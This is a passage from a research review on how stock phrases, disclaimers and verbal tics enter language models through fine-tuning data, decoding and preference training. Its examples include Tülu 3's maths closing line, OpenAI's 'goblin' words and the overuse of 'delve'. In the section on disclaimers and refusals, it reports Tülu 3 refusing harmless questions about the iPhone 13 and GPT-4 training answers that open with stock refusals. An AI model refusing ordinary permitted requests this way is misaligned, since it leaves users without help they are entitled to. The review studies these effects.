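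*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that, across six pairs of base and finished models, instruction tuning raised calibration error by an average of 13.1% and the chat format increased it further. The pairs don't separate the effect of SFT from that of later training, so the increase can't be attributed to SFT alone.

### Why a drop at SFT doesn't identify the cause

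Averaged over the 15 tasks, Olmo 3's semantic diversity was about 0.32 in the base model and 0.12 in the Think model after SFT. Comparing checkpoints like this can establish when diversity falls, but Karouzos and colleagues didn't measure the diversity of the two teachers' responses, so their results don't show whether the model copied the narrowness of those responses or added to it.

Even if the model only copied its teachers, their narrowness would still need an explanation. Both teachers had been through post-training, and the habits they passed on could have come from human-written data, preference training or their base models. Comparing two SFT datasets that differ in teachers, content and starting model can't separate these influences.

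### Comparisons with people

Almost all these studies use the base model as their standard, but a base model's answers don't necessarily vary the way human answers do. Fortier and colleagues, for example, have no human metaphors to compare with, so they can't tell whether many people also describe time as a river.

Parikh's study is an exception because it compares the 105 released models with people. It uses a survey from around 2004 in which US undergraduates listed examples of categories, and counts only each student's first answer. Across 20 shared categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. When asked for a tree, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31% of the students'. For countries, the models' answers varied more than the students', because most students named their own country.

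This mainly compares populations. Each student gave one first answer, so the survey can't show how much one person's answers would vary. Most of the models had preference training as well as SFT. Still, the comparison suggests that consulting several assistants is a poor substitute for asking several people.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) comes closer to testing SFT itself, because it fine-tuned a model on human feedback on essays and compared the model's comments with the human ones. The model used significantly fewer unique words than people did in every type of feedback, after controlling for length, and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often. It also asked questions in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of the human comments in the training data. A model that reproduced the distribution of its training data would have matched the human comments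 on all these measures, so narrow data can't fully explain the differences. But the model was trained on a small dataset for two epochs, so the mismatch could come from limited data or the decoding settings rather than from cross-entropy itself.

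## Traced cases: how stock phrases pass from demonstrations into a model

Some habits of fine-tuned models are stock phrases, such as a standard disclaimer or closing line. These are easier to trace than a general loss of variety because researchers can search the training data for the exact wording.

### How a phrase becomes a habit

A phrase typically passes from the references into a model's answers in four steps:

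1. The phrase becomes common in the references. A style guide may ask for it, a few prolific annotators may favour it, or a model that wrote the references may use it often.
2. It suits many different prompts, so the evidence for it pools across the dataset. A fact about spinach belongs only in answers about spinach, but "Great question!" can open an answer to almost anything.
3. The fine-tuned model reproduces roughly the same rate, because that minimises the cross-entropy loss.
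4. Decoding settings raise the rate if the phrase is already the likeliest choice.

The last step can have a large effect. Suppose 40% of references open with "Great question!" and six other openings have 10% each. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results:

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 6 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.22} \approx 0.73$$

At temperature 0.5, a model that had learned the shares perfectly would open 73% of its responses with "Great question!", and each of the other openings would fall from 10% to about 4.5%. Under greedy decoding, it would open every response with "Great question!". Even a fairly rare phrase can become dominant if the alternatives are rarer. At temperature 0.5, an opening with a 5% share and 950 alternatives at 0.1% each would rise to 72%.

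These figures hold only if every opening begins with a different token, because decoding chooses one token at a time. If the six other openings all began with "The", that word would have a probability of 60%. "Great question!" would then fall to 31% at temperature 0.5 and would never appear under greedy decoding.

Models are especially likely to learn stock openings because every reference has an opening, and the model predicts the first token from the prompt alone. A dataset of 10,000 references therefore has 10,000 examples of much the same choice. Stock closings are similar, since an offer of further help can follow a recipe as easily as an answer to a tax question, and the main alternative at that point is the token that ends the response.

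The next word depends much more on the subject in the middle of a response than at the start. A verbal tic can still be frequent there because it has many chances to appear. A word with a 1% probability at each of 50 places would appear in about 40% of responses at temperature 1. Greedy decoding would never produce it if another word were more likely at each place, so a low temperature tends to suppress such tics while making a common opening more frequent.

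### A closing line in Tülu 3

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) noticed that Tülu 3 often ended its solutions to maths problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in over 100,000 of the roughly 940,000 examples in the model's SFT data. When a prompt has two parts numbered "1." and "2.", 93% of the reference responses contain it.

Murray and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of these examples, some with the phrase and some with only the phrase deleted, and measured how often each model used the phrase on two-part maths problems. Models trained only on references without the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as its source. In the other mixtures, the rate of use changed with the number of references that did or didn't contain the phrase. This supports the view that the model learns a probability for the phrase from the data.

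Tülu 3 associates this closing with one type of problem, so a phrase doesn't have to suit every prompt for a model to learn it. The model learns the phrase from the combined examples of prompts it treats as alike. Models can also learn when to omit a phrase. Tülu 3 learned to leave out introductions such as "Sure, here is the code" when a prompt contained "Write a Python function".

Later training doesn't reliably remove such habits. Murray and colleagues followed three other habits, including the missing introductions, through DPO and reinforcement learning. These sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker, but they generally didn't disappear.

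### Disclaimers, refusals and cut-off dates

"As an AI language model" is probably the best-known piece of assistant boilerplate. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted this and similar phrases in two pretraining corpora, in the Tülu 3 SFT data, and in the preference data for OLMo 2. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | SFT data | Preference data |
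|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Dolma has about 730 copies of the first phrase in 2.6 trillion tokens, while the SFT data has about 1,700 in 650 million. The Pile predates the wide use of chatbots, but Dolma includes assistant transcripts from the web. Šekrst had expected a model pretrained on such text to pick up the disclaimer.

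The 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 picked up the phrase "I don't have feelings" during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than pretraining. Šekrst gave the model the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and recorded the probability of several next words. At the end of pretraining, "access" had a probability of 96% and "feelings" 0.1%, which resembles how often people write each phrase in ordinary English. After SFT, "access" had 24% and "feelings" 25%. The share of longer continuations in which the model wrote about itself as an AI rose from 1.8% to 31.1%.

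Preference training barely changed the probability of "feelings", but it halved how often the model said it was conscious when asked directly, from 25.2% to 12.4%. The model thus learned most of the wording from SFT, and preference training affected which answer it gave. The habit of writing about itself as an AI also depended on the chat format. When Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is, the SFT model did this in only 7.1% of continuations.

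These counts don't show who wrote the disclaimers, but in the dataset examined by *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025), GPT-4 wrote the answers. From a manual check of hundreds of them, the paper reports that about 15% contained phrases such as "a language model" or "my knowledge update", usually followed by a stock refusal and then a more general answer. For example, the answer to a question about recent events at Marina Bay gave early 2023 as the date of the model's latest knowledge. A newer model trained on this answer would learn GPT-4's date, even if its own pretraining data were more recent.

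A model can also learn to refuse questions that contain a particular term. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 refused a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A keyword search of the SFT data found several reference responses that declined to give technical details of the phone. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the model's refusals, since Apple released the phone in 2021 and the base model's knowledge runs to December 2023. A few such references may be enough to teach the refusal because the dataset has few ordinary answers about the phone to offset them.

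### Models that name another company as their maker

Some models also misidentify their developer. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named a different organisation, most often OpenAI. Its prompts were designed to draw out information, as were those in *STEMMA* (2026), a framework for testing whether models identify themselves consistently. In one STEMMA prompt, a user asks which model they are talking to so that they can manage a subscription. Wrong answers may be less common in ordinary conversations.

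A model fine-tuned on the outputs of another company's model can easily learn to give that company's name, but a model's answer about its identity doesn't prove whether it was trained this way. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) points out that a wrong answer may come from web pretraining data, which includes other models' outputs, or that the model may simply invent an identity. Phi-4 learned heavily from GPT outputs but didn't have the highest score for confused identity, which the paper attributes to careful curation of identity data.

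Models from the largest developers may have less trouble identifying themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials. Non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were less reliable. These results may not apply to models from smaller developers.

Developers can add reference responses that state the right identity, but a model may generalise them too far. Tülu 3's training data includes only 220 identity prompts, which teach the model that the Allen Institute for AI made it. Murray and colleagues found that the model sometimes also said the institute had made other companies' models.

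### Searching for boilerplate and removing it

Most dataset builders start by filtering for keywords. For Tülu 3, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) removed responses that contained keywords such as "OpenAI" or information about models or their developers. Yet the 1,700 copies of "as an AI language model" that Šekrst found come from the published Tülu 3 data. A search for company names misses disclaimers that don't name a company. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also removed cut-off dates and mentions of other models.

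*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* removed identity phrases from GPT-4 answers by searching for a list of patterns, checking each match by hand and rewriting the answer. This keeps the useful part of a reference, but it would be slow on a dataset with millions of examples.

*Jais 3* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for automatic filtering. Its developers adapted an existing family of models to Arabic and reused 13.7 million chat records from that family's training data. They dropped all 789,812 records in which the assistant's turn contained another model's name. A judge model confirmed that the assistant was identifying itself as another model in only 27,120 of these. The filter therefore removed about 28 other records for each confirmed case, some of which may have been useful answers about AI.

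Of the confirmed cases, 81% named ChatGPT and 84% were in the reasoning that precedes the answer, so a search limited to final answers would have missed most of them. In another delivery of model-written data, the *Jais 3* team found the teacher's name in 1,554 reasoning traces and the instructions given to the teacher in 23,440. They also rewrote 69,225 system prompts (the instructions placed before a conversation) that named the original model family.

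These projects report what they removed, but not how the same model would have behaved without the filter. Rosser and Lee tested this in an Alignment Forum post and found that filtering often failed. They fine-tuned a late-stage Olmo 3 7B base model on about 25,000 examples from its own SFT data. They used several methods to rank the examples by their likely influence on a habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again.

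One habit was telling users that their feelings were valid. Only about 0.2% of the training examples contained such wording, but removing the 10% of examples ranked highest didn't make the model say it less often. The ranking methods may have missed some examples with that wording. However, Rosser and Lee also deleted all the bold formatting from the training data, and the model used bold just as often. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced only refusals.

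The difference from Tülu 3's closing line is probably due to where the habits came from. "I hope it is correct" entered through the SFT data, whereas the Olmo 3 base model had already been trained on assistant conversations, including Tülu 3 data, before fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee suggest that fine-tuning brings out a general assistant style the base model has already learned. Their suggestion is supported by the fact that training only on coding problems also produced most of the habits, although validation of feelings and bold formatting were less prominent. When they started from an earlier base model, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validation of feelings.

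The experiment was small, and the fine-tuned model gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released version. But the results suggest that deleting a phrase from the reference responses works best when the base model doesn't already use that phrase.

### OpenAI's goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces a verbal habit to a reward rather than to human demonstrations. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so staff investigated its verbal tics and found the increase. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the numbers didn't seem alarming at the time.

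Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, they had about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest.

The instructions explained part of the pattern, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. Staff compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

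OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common with those instructions, their use also rose by nearly the same proportion when the instructions were absent. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

According to OpenAI, demonstrations helped strengthen the habit. The reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs became SFT references, and training on them made the model more likely to use the words again. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

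The evidence that the reward encouraged the creature references is stronger than the evidence that SFT reinforced them. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Reused outputs could explain this, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may also have contributed. Murray and colleagues trained the same model with and without Tülu 3's closing line in its data, but OpenAI doesn't report a similar comparison for the creature references.

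OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words from its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI gave Codex, its coding tool, an instruction not to mention such creatures. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the exception, "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant". eWeek also attributes the rewards to human reviewers, but OpenAI's account mentions only a reward signal. The Codex instruction suppressed the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction and restore the creature references.

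### When a model's outputs become the next references

A phrase can become more or less common from one model to the next even if each model copies its references perfectly. The table follows an opening that starts at 40%, with six other openings at 10% each. In each round, the developer trains a model on the current references and uses that model's outputs for the next set.

| How the developer makes the next references | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
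|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample at temperature 1 and keep everything | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Sample at temperature 0.5 and keep everything | 40% | 73% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| Sample at temperature 1 and keep responses with the phrase twice as often as others | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% |
| Sample at temperature 1 and keep responses with the phrase half as often as others | 40% | 25% | 14% | 8% |
| Sample at temperature 1, but take half the references from people who use the phrase 10% of the time | 40% | 25% | 18% | 14% |

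A low temperature strengthens only the leading phrase. In the second row, each rival opening falls from 10% to 4.5% and then to 0.4%.

Selection works differently, because it can make a rare phrase common. If *s* is the share of responses with the phrase and *r* is how much more often the developer keeps them than other responses, the new share *s*′ satisfies

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = r\,\frac{s}{1-s}$$

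The phrase becomes more common when *r* is above 1, holds steady at 1 and becomes rarer below 1. With a mild preference of *r* = 1.5, a phrase that starts at 1% reaches about 7% after five rounds and 37% after ten. A reward that favours a phrase during reinforcement learning similarly makes it more common in the outputs available for reuse.

New human writing limits this growth. If half of each new set comes from people who use the phrase 10% of the time, the phrase's share levels off at only about 16% with the same preference of 1.5. Without new writing, rare phrases can also disappear when a set of references happens not to include them.

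Real training is less predictable because each new model may start from a base model with its own tendencies. A phrase that no longer appears in the references can persist from the base model, as bold formatting did for Rosser and Lee. And filters lower *r* only for phrases that developers know to look for. OpenAI's first check covered goblins and gremlins because a safety researcher happened to notice them, and the company found the raccoons and pigeons only after searching GPT-5.5's training data.

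## Word-count studies of overused phrases and their disputed cause

Researchers can do a word-count study without the training data or any idea of which phrase to look for, both of which they need to trace a phrase to its source. They sample text from a model, compare each word's frequency with its frequency in human writing, and list the words with the largest excess. This method is good at finding overused words, but researchers still disagree about whether the words come from demonstrations or from preference training.

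### Defining and measuring a verbal tic

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Frequency alone isn't enough, because a technical answer may have to repeat a term, and reassurance may suit someone who has shared a personal problem. They therefore propose two measures for a pattern in *N* responses:

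$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i, \qquad U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i A_i$$

Here *c* is 1 if response *i* contains the pattern, and *A* is 1 if at least one use in that response is unnecessary or inappropriate. If 30 of 100 responses contain "It's worth noting" and 20 of those 30 don't need it, *I* is 30% and *U* is 20%. Software can count *I*, but *U* requires a judgement about context. Both tend to rise with response length, so a fair comparison also has to report length.

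*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined whether uses of the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" were correct and needed. Five commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. Of 307 uses by the models, four were wrong, but 53% were unneeded, either because nothing in the context had suggested X or because the answer had already ruled it out. Of 33 human uses, 33% were unneeded. At those rates, a model that used the construction five times as often as people would produce about eight times as many unneeded uses. These shares are rough, since a language model assigned the labels, and two people with a background in linguistics agreed on the main category in only 77 of 100 cases.

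Wu and colleagues reviewed research and user reports on eight developers' models up to 1 October 2026 and found few measurements like this for the newest releases. Most published studies had tested older models, and much of the evidence on current ones came from user posts without full prompts or outputs. The same name can also refer to different models. Xiaomi replaced a model three days after launch to reduce repeated tool calls, but kept the name. Peng and colleagues tested recent models, but their study covers only one construction and none of the developers' flagships.

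### Words that 67 models have in common

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built lists of overused words and phrases by dividing each one's frequency in model output by its frequency in human text. They typically generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing per model from prompts posted on Reddit. For single words, the human baseline was wordfreq, a list of word frequencies compiled from many kinds of text. For two- and three-word phrases, it was a mixture of Reddit fiction and out-of-copyright books, with common words such as "the" removed.

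Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as the baseline and "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often. The largest ratios come from patterns that people almost never write. For example, a name that appears once per billion words in human text and 85 times per million in a model's stories has a ratio of 85,000, although it makes up less than 0.01% of the model's words. Common constructions can't have ratios this high. Some models used "It's not X, it's Y" about six times as often as people, but readers may notice this overuse more than that of a rare word with a much higher ratio.

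To compare models, Paech and colleagues listed the 120 words and 40 three-word phrases that each model over-represented most. A word or phrase had to appear in responses to at least three prompts, so that the name of one story's hero couldn't dominate a list. "Flickered" was on the word lists of 66 of the 67 models. "Voice barely whisper", which is "voice barely above a whisper" without the common words, was on the phrase lists of 46.

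Part of this overlap comes from comparing fiction with a general word list. "Muttered", "nodded" and "grinned" are also among the most widely shared words, and all three are ordinary in fiction but uncommon in news or encyclopaedias, so a human novelist would probably overuse them too by this measure. The prompts also matter. "Containment" was on 78% of the lists and "addendum" on 75%, perhaps because several prompts asked for stories in the form of official reports. The phrase lists are better evidence because their baseline includes fiction. The models' lists also resembled one another more than they resembled lists from human authors, so genre doesn't explain all of the overlap.

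There are at least three other explanations for the overlap:

- **Common pretraining data.** Models may have learned the same clichés from the same web pages and books. But they don't simply repeat the most frequent words. Parikh found that the models' favourite one-word answer was the commonest word in general text, among all the answers they gave, in only 14 of 96 categories.
- **Training on other models' outputs.** *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that "a testament to the" appears 163 times per million words in a collection of model-written English and never in the matching human collection. The phrase is rare or absent in base models but common in instruction-tuned models from different companies, which could have picked it up from one another through synthetic data.
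- **Similar preferences.** Human raters and reward models at different companies may favour the same kind of prose.

The lists aren't evidence for one of these explanations over another, because models would have words in common under each of them. Paech and colleagues also found that models from the same family had more similar lists, but such models often have similar pretraining data, demonstrations and preference data.

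### The search for the source of "delve"

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, studied overuse in scientific writing, where they could compare models with people writing in the same genre. They identified overused words in three steps:

1. They compared word frequencies in PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, in 2020 and 2024. About 7,300 words had become significantly more common. They worked down from the largest increases, setting aside words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50.
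2. They had GPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries, which gave them human and model texts on the same subjects.
3. They kept the words from the list of 50 that GPT-3.5 also used significantly more than the human authors.

This left 21 words, including "delves", "intricate", "underscores" and "showcasing". "Delves" rose from 0.2 to 14.4 uses per million words in PubMed and appeared 183 times per million in GPT-3.5's abstracts. A later model, GPT-4o mini, used "delves" only 23 times per million but "underscores" 1,049 times, compared with 60 for GPT-3.5. A list of overused words made for one model can therefore be out of date for the next.

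Juzek and Ward then looked for the cause. The words were much rarer in other abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in GPT-3.5's output, so the model probably didn't copy their frequency from pretraining data of that kind. Juzek and Ward list fine-tuning data as another possible cause and say they found no evidence for it. This doesn't count against demonstrations, because OpenAI's weren't public and none of the collections they searched consists of assistant responses.

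Juzek and Ward also considered a conjecture from the press that models pick up "delve" from annotators' English. Companies often hire annotators in Africa and Asia, where the word may be more common, particularly in Nigeria. It could then enter a model through the responses annotators write as well as the ones they prefer. Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which the 21 words were especially common. This is weak evidence against the conjecture, because most of the national collections they searched have only about a million words. "Delve" appears about once or twice per million words in ordinary news and abstracts, so even a threefold difference between countries would be hard to detect. In 2025, they described the conjecture as still unsubstantiated.

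To test whether architecture explains the overuse, Juzek and Ward compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which have the same architecture. They measured per-word entropy, which is lower when a text is easier for the model to predict.

| Text | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.62 | 1.05 |
| GPT-3.5 abstracts | 1.63 | 0.89 |

The base model predicted the two kinds of abstract about equally well, while the chat model predicted GPT-3.5's better. Some part of the later training had moved Llama 2 towards GPT-3.5's style, though not necessarily towards these 21 words.

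Juzek and Ward suspected that preference training caused the overuse, and asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. Overall, participants showed no significant preference. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, about 58% of choices favoured the version without the words, perhaps because participants had learned to associate "delve" with ChatGPT. The researchers had also forced GPT-3.5 to include certain words, which may have made those abstracts worse.

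### The case for preference training

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tried again with a better design. They gave the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of about 9,850 PubMed abstracts and had each model continue them. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the instruct model's, an increase of 8,342%. The base model wrote only about 2.3 million words, so the percentage depends on one or two occurrences of the word in its text. The overall pattern is more reliable. Of the 814 words that the instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also significantly more common in the instruct model's text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

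For the new preference experiment, Juzek and Ward had the instruct model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded versions that contained any of the 21 words from their first study, to avoid a backlash against "delve". They paired each version containing many of the words that had become more common in the instruct model with one of similar length containing few. They recruited 400 people in countries where AI companies often hire annotators, 90% of them in Africa, and kept 4,039 ratings after excluding careless participants. Participants preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant effect.

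Juzek and Ward argue that such slight preferences become entrenched when a company collects them at scale. More ratings measure a preference more precisely, but they don't make it stronger. The effect on the model depends on the strength of the penalty, β, for moving away from the SFT model. DPO assumes that the log odds of one response beating another equal the difference in their rewards, so a 52.4% win rate implies a difference of

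$$\log\frac{0.524}{0.476} \approx 0.096$$

With β = 0.1, the value Paech and colleagues used for DPO, the optimum multiplies the odds of the favoured version by exp(0.096/0.1), or about 2.6. But the words at the top of Juzek and Ward's list became 16 to 84 times as common. Annotator preferences could account for such increases only if the penalty were much weaker or the company's own annotators had much stronger preferences than the participants. "Nuanced" fits the explanation particularly badly, because it had the largest increase of any word but versions containing it won only 46.6% of the time.

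Reward models sometimes have stronger preferences than people. Peng and colleagues took answers that used "not X, but Y" unnecessarily and reordered it to "Y, not X". Three of five reward models scored the original higher in 68% to 77% of untied comparisons, a fourth favoured it less strongly, and the fifth favoured the reordered version. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 compare the original with a version without the contrast. The original scored 0.63, where 0.5 is a tie, whether or not the context called for a contrast. Training on such judgements could make the construction more common, even where it adds nothing.

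### Separating SFT from preference training

The Llama comparisons can't show which stage is responsible, because the instruct and chat versions had both SFT and preference training. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that instruction tuning also differs between the versions, but say it isn't known to contribute to overuse. SFT can teach a phrase, as the closing line in Tülu 3's maths answers shows, so researchers can't assume it had no effect on "nuanced".

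Base models already differ stylistically from human writing before instruction tuning. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared models with a human baseline on 24 stylistic features. Four base models differed significantly on 17 to 20 of them, and their instruction-tuned versions on 18 to 22. Later training can also remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports four em dashes in about 8,200 words from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and none in about 9,200 from the instruct version, although some other assistants are known for overusing them.

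Comparing the base model with the SFT checkpoint would show how much overuse is present before preference training starts. Peng and colleagues made this comparison for "not X, but Y" in five families of open models. The table shows how the number of uses per 10,000 characters changed at each stage.

| Family | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.02 | no checkpoint tested |
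| Tülu 3 | +0.02 | +0.15 |
| Olmo 2 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| MiMo | +0.13 | no checkpoint tested |
| InternLM2 | +0.17 | no checkpoint tested |

The construction became more common at every stage, and DPO had a larger effect than SFT in both families where Peng and colleagues could compare them. But the SFT figures are fragile. Excluding answers that hit the length limit turns Olmo 2's increase at SFT into a decrease, and much of MiMo's rate comes from concentrated repetition.

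Ten of the twelve open-model checkpoints also used the construction less often than people did. On the tasks Peng and colleagues used to compare models with people, these ten used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 for people and 2.4 to 8.7 for the commercial models. The training stages that slightly raised a low rate in open models may therefore not be the ones that produced a high rate in commercial models.

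The preference data doesn't clearly explain the increase at DPO. In Tülu 3's data, 86 of about 272,000 preferred answers contained the construction, compared with 75 of the rejected ones. In Olmo 2's, 253 of about 377,000 preferred answers contained it, compared with 200 of the rejected ones. After adjusting for answer length and the proportion of Chinese text, Peng and colleagues found no clear difference between preferred and rejected answers in either dataset. DPO may have encouraged a broader style that includes the construction, or the increase may have another cause. Peng and colleagues call their evidence observational and propose retraining models from the same SFT checkpoint with edited preference pairs.

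### Comparing demonstrations with the model trained on them

The most direct way to test whether demonstrations cause a word's overuse would be to count the word in an SFT dataset and in the outputs of the model trained on it. Juzek and Ward, Paech and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues didn't do this. Parikh came closest by studying "serendipity", a word that Olmo 3.1 32B started to choose during SFT when asked to pick any word. It appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, yet the SFT model chose it 14% of the time.

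This doesn't necessarily mean that SFT exaggerated the data, because the relevant rate is the word's share among examples that ask for a random word, not its share of the whole dataset. Some examples include a simulated tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity" (21 times). The usual loss excludes tool output, so these examples would directly train the model to write the word only if the assistant repeated it. Parikh calls the link a correlation and suggests training a model with and without the examples.

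Later training made the model choose "serendipity" less often, 7% of the time after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The smaller Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models never chose it in 50 attempts at any stage. In this case, preference training reduced a habit that had appeared at SFT, the opposite of what Juzek and Ward propose for scientific vocabulary.

A fuller test would follow many words through every stage of training. Researchers would hold back some prompts and their references from the SFT data, sample responses to those prompts at temperature 1 from each checkpoint, and count the same words in the references and the responses. The table uses invented rates per million words to show how they could interpret the results.

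| Base model | References | After SFT | After preference training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | The model copied its demonstrations |
| 5 | 40 | 80 | 80 | SFT exaggerated a habit in the demonstrations |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 80 | Preference training introduced the habit |
| 40 | 5 | 35 | 35 | The habit came from the base model and SFT barely reduced it |

Olmo 3 would suit this test because its data and checkpoints are public. The RL-Zero models that Karouzos and colleagues studied could also show whether a word becomes common without SFT or DPO.

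Even then, the test would show only how a word entered that particular model. Both sides of the dispute could be right about the same word, but for different models. The word could become common in one of Olmo 3's teacher models because raters liked it, then pass to Olmo 3 through demonstrations.
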